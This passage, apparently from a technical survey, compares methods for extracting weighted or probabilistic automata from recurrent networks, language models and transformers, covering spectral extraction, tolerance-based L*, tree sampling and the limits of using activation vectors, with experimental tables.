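
Okudono and colleagues confirm every counterexample by comparing outputs, but they read the hidden state to decide which words to try. A method without this step can treat the network as a strict black box, so it works on any architecture, including a model that someone else hosts and that returns only its outputs. The drawback is that an output contains less information than the hidden state. After a recurrent network reads a word, its hidden state determines how it will respond to every continuation, while its output is a single number about that word.

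The difference is smaller for language models, which at every position give a probability to each possible next symbol and to the end of the word. With an alphabet of ten symbols, one run on a 20-symbol word yields 21 distributions of 11 probabilities each, or 231 numbers.

### Choosing the words in advance

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, extract a WFA without any equivalence query:

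1. Draw random words. Collect all their beginnings as prefixes and all their endings as suffixes, until there are enough of both.
2. Run the network on every prefix followed by every suffix, and again with each symbol inserted between the two. The outputs fill a block H of the Hankel matrix and one block H_σ for each symbol.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of H, keep the r largest singular values and build a WFA with r states.

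The last step of spectral extraction uses the same linear algebra as the regression method, except that the user chooses the number of states instead of a rank tolerance. The main difference is that spectral extraction starts with a large table and never extends it, whereas L* extends its table after each counterexample. Spectral extraction finds an exact WFA only if its table has the same rank as the infinite Hankel matrix, and the procedure doesn't check this.

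This procedure does not search for counterexamples, so its result depends on the prefixes and suffixes chosen at the start. The earlier example network halves its output with every letter a but stops at 0.2, so it returns 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and so on. If the only prefixes and suffixes are ε and a, the block H has rank one, and the procedure returns a one-state WFA that gives the word of j letters the value 0.512ʲ. This value approaches 0 on long words, while the network's output stays at 0.2. If the prefixes and suffixes are all words of up to three letters, the block has rank four, and the resulting four-state WFA matches the network exactly.

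Filling the blocks takes a lot of computation when there are many prefixes and suffixes. With 1,000 prefixes, 1,000 suffixes and ten symbols, the blocks have 11 million entries, compared with at most 4,400 for an L* table with 20 rows and 20 columns. If every entry were a different word, filling the blocks would take almost four days at 30 milliseconds per run. In practice, it takes less time because many entries share a word and a graphics processor can run many words at once.

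Eyraud and Ayache (2021), in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, tested words drawn from the uniform distribution over symbols and words generated by the network itself, which is a language model. They measured how often the WFA and the network disagreed about the most probable next symbol. On 48 synthetic problems from a 2012 competition called PAutomaC, the average disagreement was 33.4% with uniform words and 25.4% with words from the network. Larger tables also helped on most problems, but on the more realistic problems of a later competition, SPiCe, only three of 14 extractions finished with 3,000 prefixes and suffixes.

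Sampling words from the network fills the table mostly with words to which the network assigns high probability. This suits a WFA that has to predict typical words, but it makes the table even less likely to include a rare word on which the network behaves unexpectedly. Sampling this way also requires a network that can generate words. If the network returns only a score, the user needs uniform sampling or a set of real inputs.

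### How accurate spectral extraction is

In their 2018 experiments, Ayache and colleagues used uniform sampling. They scored how well each WFA ranked the network's five most probable next symbols, where 1 is a perfect score. Of the 47 synthetic problems for which they list results, the score was above 0.9 on 28 and below 0.6 on six.

Some of the WFAs gave words negative probabilities, because the linear algebra doesn't prevent it. On truck fuel consumption data, this happened for more than 40% of test words when the WFA had many states. Ayache and colleagues replaced these values with 10⁻³⁰. This barely worsened the overall fit, so they concluded that the network assigns these words extremely low probabilities. A WFA like this can still be useful for predicting common words, but it's a poor basis for claims about rare ones.

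Eyraud and Ayache's WFAs vary widely in how well they approximate the network, though they describe them as good approximations. The WFA and the network predicted different next symbols 0 to 78.5% of the time on the synthetic problems, and more than 50% of the time on 13 of the 14 SPiCe problems. These are the best results among all the table sizes and numbers of states they tried. Choosing a WFA this way requires comparing many WFAs with the network on sample words, a test that the procedure itself doesn't include.

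Choosing the number of states from the singular values takes less computation. For most networks, Eyraud and Ayache found a few large values followed by a long plateau of very small ones. They take this as evidence that the networks almost compute functions of finite rank, which are the functions a WFA can compute. They also report that stopping at the start of the plateau gives results close to the best. But in their detailed figures, this choice raised the disagreement by more than ten percentage points on 25 of the 48 synthetic problems, and by 59 in the worst case. The small singular values evidently carry some information that matters for prediction.

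The best WFAs had about 175 states on average. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, a WFA of that size has about 613,000 weights, compared with two million parameters in the networks' recurrent layers.

### Comparing next-symbol probabilities

Spectral extraction stores the probabilities of whole words, which shrink quickly with length. If each letter of a 20-letter word has probability 1/2, the word's probability is below one in a million even before counting its end marker, so an error on it hardly affects the singular values. Weiss and colleagues' 2019 method for language models stores conditional probabilities instead. Each entry in its table is the probability of a word's last symbol given all the symbols before it, and this probability does not shrink as words get longer.

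The method adapts L* to extract a probabilistic deterministic automaton, which is in one state at a time and has a next-symbol distribution for each state. Two rows of L*'s table count as equal if their corresponding entries all differ by at most a tolerance t, usually 0.1. Without this tolerance, nearly every word would need its own state, because a trained network rarely gives exactly the same probabilities twice.

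Like nearness in the regression search, this comparison is not transitive, so Weiss and colleagues build the states in steps. They group similar rows, then split the groups until each symbol leads from any one group to only one group. Next, they split any group whose rows are not all within t of one another. This can leave a symbol leading from one group to several, so they split groups again wherever that happens.

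For an equivalence query, they sample words from both the network and the automaton, up to 500 in their experiments, and compare the two models' next-symbol distributions after every prefix of each word. If the distributions after a prefix differ by more than t, that prefix is a counterexample, and they add all its prefixes to the table as rows. If they find no counterexample, they accept the automaton. They mention the regression search as a more sophisticated alternative but found sampling effective enough.

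The user can stop the extraction at any time. The algorithm then builds an automaton from the current table and sends each missing transition to the best available match. Because it processes the most probable prefixes first, an early stop mainly affects unlikely words. Whenever it stops, the automaton's next-symbol probabilities are within t of the network's after every prefix in the table. The regression method has no such guarantee for an interrupted run, because truncating the singular values can leave errors even on words in the table.

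However, the guarantee applies only to individual predictions. If the automaton gives every letter of a 20-letter word a probability of 0.6 and the network gives 0.5, each prediction is within the tolerance, but the probabilities for the whole word differ by a factor of about 38. A fixed tolerance can also be too coarse for a large alphabet. For one network with 20 symbols, the algorithm accepted a single-state automaton whose most probable next symbol differed from the network's 37.6% of the time. In a slightly different setup with t = 0.05, the algorithm produced an automaton with 152 states, and the disagreement fell to 9.3%.

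### Results against spectral extraction and n-grams

Weiss and colleagues compared their method with spectral extraction and with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from the few symbols before it. They estimated the n-grams from up to five million words generated by the networks. For spectral extraction and n-grams, they tried many sizes and report the best result. The table gives the share of next-symbol predictions on which each model disagreed with the network, for all three of their small artificial languages and five of the ten SPiCe problems:

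| Network's training data | Symbols | Tolerance method | Spectral extraction | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of nine states | 2 | 0% (9 states) | 0% (80 states) | 12.9% |
| Cycle of five states | 5 | 0% (5 states) | 0.2% (49 states) | 12.0% |
| Parity of zeros and ones | 2 | 0% (4 states) | 0% (44 states) | 18.9% |
| SPiCe 0 | 4 | 8.4% (4,988 states) | 5.3% (150 states) | 9.6% |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 8.0% (962 states) | 26.3% (7 states) | 27.8% |
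| SPiCe 4 (English verbs, by letter) | 33 | 30.1% (4,999 states) | 45.3% (450 states) | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 59.3% (5,000 states) | 70.5% (17 states) | 28.5% |
| SPiCe 9 | 11 | 50.3% (4,992 states) | 30.3% (44 states) | 12.3% |

On the three artificial languages, the tolerance method recovered the exact automaton that generated the training data, in at most 73 seconds. Spectral extraction predicted almost equally well but needed many more states. The n-grams did worst because these languages require remembering the whole word. Sampling was enough to answer the equivalence queries, and none of the three extractions used more than two counterexamples.

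The SPiCe problems were harder. The tolerance method was more accurate than spectral extraction on eight of the ten, but n-grams were the most accurate on six, including English verbs. Eyraud and Ayache also found that n-grams did very well on these problems. Many real sequences depend mostly on the last few symbols, and n-grams predict from only those symbols. Apart from the one-state automaton, no SPiCe extraction passed its equivalence query. Most ended near the limit of 5,000 rows, with automata too large to read.

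This experiment shows that a method can extract an exactly correct automaton for small targets without reading the network's hidden state. On large targets, the main obstacle was the size of the automaton that the table required, and a better search for counterexamples would not have removed it. The experiment does not directly test regression, because the spectral baseline was the method of Ayache and colleagues, without counterexamples.

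### From a hidden-state search to random trees

da Silva and Yovine, in a paper they describe as work in progress, adapt the 2021 algorithm for nested languages that relies on an A* search through a recurrent network's hidden states. The original algorithm writes each well-formed word as a tree. An opening parenthesis becomes a node with two branches, one for what it encloses and one for the matching closing parenthesis with everything after it. A version of L* then learns an automaton that reads trees.

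Da Silva and Yovine replace the A* search with random sampling. They draw random trees and compare the automaton's outputs with the network's, so the method also works on transformers. The sample grows with each query, as in the PAC test for words.

They also noticed that the original algorithm never asks the network about ill-formed words. Some trees spell an unbalanced word such as (() because a closing parenthesis is missing, and for these the algorithm assumes that the answer is "no". If the network accepts such words, the extracted grammar gives no sign of it. da Silva and Yovine therefore tested a second version, which passes these words to the network and learns from its answers. The table counts the queries about ill-formed words and how many of them the target accepted:

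| Target | States, "no" assumed | Accepted | States, network asked | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nested languages | 1 to 4 | 0 of 24,228 | 1 to 4 | 0 of 24,228 |
| Accepts every word | 2 | 684 of 684 | 21 | 33,478 of 33,478 |
| Balanced words, with or without an extra closing parenthesis in front | 2 | 134 of 708 | 12 | 1,777 of 8,576 |
| Transformer trained on balanced parentheses | 2 | 33 of 78 | 53 | 9,535 of 12,001 |

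For the version that assumes "no", a separate check sent the same words to the target without showing the answers to the learner. The counts are of trees, and several trees can spell the same word, so the 9,535 acceptances may represent fewer different words. Accepting even one of these unbalanced words proves that the transformer has not learned balanced parentheses exactly. Of the acceptances, 5,071 were of words with too many opening parentheses and 4,464 were of words with too many closing ones.

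The two-state automaton for the transformer corresponds exactly to the grammar of balanced parentheses, and it passed a PAC test. The test compared the automaton with the transformer's answers only on well-formed words and used an automatic "no" in place of the transformer's answer on all others, so the guarantee was correct but did not cover the network's most important errors. Because each run of the transformer was slow, da Silva and Yovine also set both the error rate and the failure probability to 5%, which requires only 74 trees for the first query.

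Another transformer, which reads from left to right, rejected every nonempty word in the sample, so the extracted automaton had only one state. The researchers left this transformer out of their main results. It may reject everything except the empty word, or it may accept some words that the sample missed. The experiments don't show whether the A* search would have found errors sooner on a recurrent network, because both versions used sampling.

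### Why regression needs a state of fixed size

The abstraction function p takes a vector of fixed length, and a recurrent network produces one after every word. This vector contains everything from the past that can still affect the network's behaviour, as a configuration does for a WFA.

The match is closest for second-order recurrent networks with linear activations, which multiply the hidden state by a different matrix for each symbol. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) proves that these networks are equivalent to WFAs. A linear p is enough for them. If the correct minimal WFA has n states, its configuration is a linear function of the outputs after n suitable continuations, and each of those outputs is a linear function of the network's hidden state. LSTMs and GRUs have no such guarantee, so a more flexible regression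 is useful for them.

State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a state of fixed size from symbol to symbol. In a single layer with the update

h′ = A_σ h + b_σ

and a linear output, adding a constant 1 to the state h turns the whole layer into a WFA with one more state than h has numbers. Real models stack several layers with nonlinear functions between them, so this exact match is lost, but the combined state of all layers still has a fixed size.

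Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) prove in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* that a state-space model can reproduce any Moore machine, a finite-state machine with an output for each state. Their construction must include the machine's current state in the input, because a plain linear update adds the effects of state and input separately. They also trained randomly initialised state-space models on data from known finite-state controllers. The models needed orders of magnitude more data than automata learning and failed to learn the controllers' state structure. So a state of the right form makes regression possible, but it may not contain anything resembling the states of a small automaton.

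### What one activation vector would provide

A transformer stores vectors for every symbol so far and uses them to process each new symbol, rather than updating a single state. A model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers stores a key and a value for each symbol in each layer. That is 18,432 numbers per symbol, or 368,640 after 20 symbols. The kernel can only compare vectors of equal length, so it cannot compare the memory after five symbols with the memory after 20.

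One could instead give p a single activation vector, such as the last layer's vector at the most recent symbol. This vector has a fixed size and determines the current output. The search algorithm would run unchanged, and every counterexample would still be real. But the vector might not contain all the information the model will use later.

Suppose a transformer returns 1 for words that begin with a and end with c, and 0 for all others. It returns 0 for both ab and bb, and its last vector can be identical for the two words. When c is added, the transformer attends to the first letter and returns 1 for abc and 0 for bbc. A recurrent network has to keep information about the first letter in its hidden state, so its states after ab and bb must differ.

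This affects the search in two ways:

- The search stops extending a word when several others have similar predictions, on the assumption that similar states lead to similar continuations. With an activation vector, even identical inputs to p do not justify this. The search could skip bbc after examining the extensions of ab.
- In a recurrent network, equal hidden states with different configurations prove that a minimal WFA is wrong. For the transformer, the correct WFA has different configurations after ab and bb although the vectors are equal, so the same inference would reject a correct automaton.

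A vector from an earlier layer, or several vectors together, might retain more of the relevant information. Only experiments can show whether a search with such a guide would find more disagreements than testing random words for the same amount of time. Weiss and colleagues note that their output-only algorithm also applies to transformers, but that the analogy between a transformer and a deterministic automaton "breaks down".

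*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is a theoretical paper that presents what it describes as the first formal reduction from decoder-only transformers, the kind used in most large language models, to weighted automata. The method requires so much computation that it has not yet been implemented for real transformers. The paper leaves to future work both low-rank approximations that would reduce the computation and the question of how small a class of weighted automata could approximate a practical transformer.

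### Rare disagreements and stated guarantees

For a recurrent network whose hidden state is accessible, the choice between guided search and sampling depends partly on how rare the disagreements are. If the network and the automaton disagree on one random word in a million, sampling needs a million runs on average to find one, which takes more than eight hours at 30 milliseconds per run. A guided search may find one in a few dozen runs if the hidden states on the path to it look unfamiliar. The hidden-state partition had this advantage on nested parentheses. But if the hidden states look familiar, a guided search may abandon the right branch and never return to it.

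Sampling provides a PAC guarantee for both recurrent networks and transformers. The guarantee does little to rule out errors much rarer than the chosen error rate, which is where guidance would help most.

Sampling also makes better use of graphics processors than guided search does. Random words do not depend on one another, so a processor can run thousands of them together, which may reduce the time per word far below 30 milliseconds. A guided search can run all the one-letter extensions of a word together, but it must compute their hidden states before choosing which longer words to try. A fair comparison would therefore give both methods the same hardware and time, rather than the same number of words.
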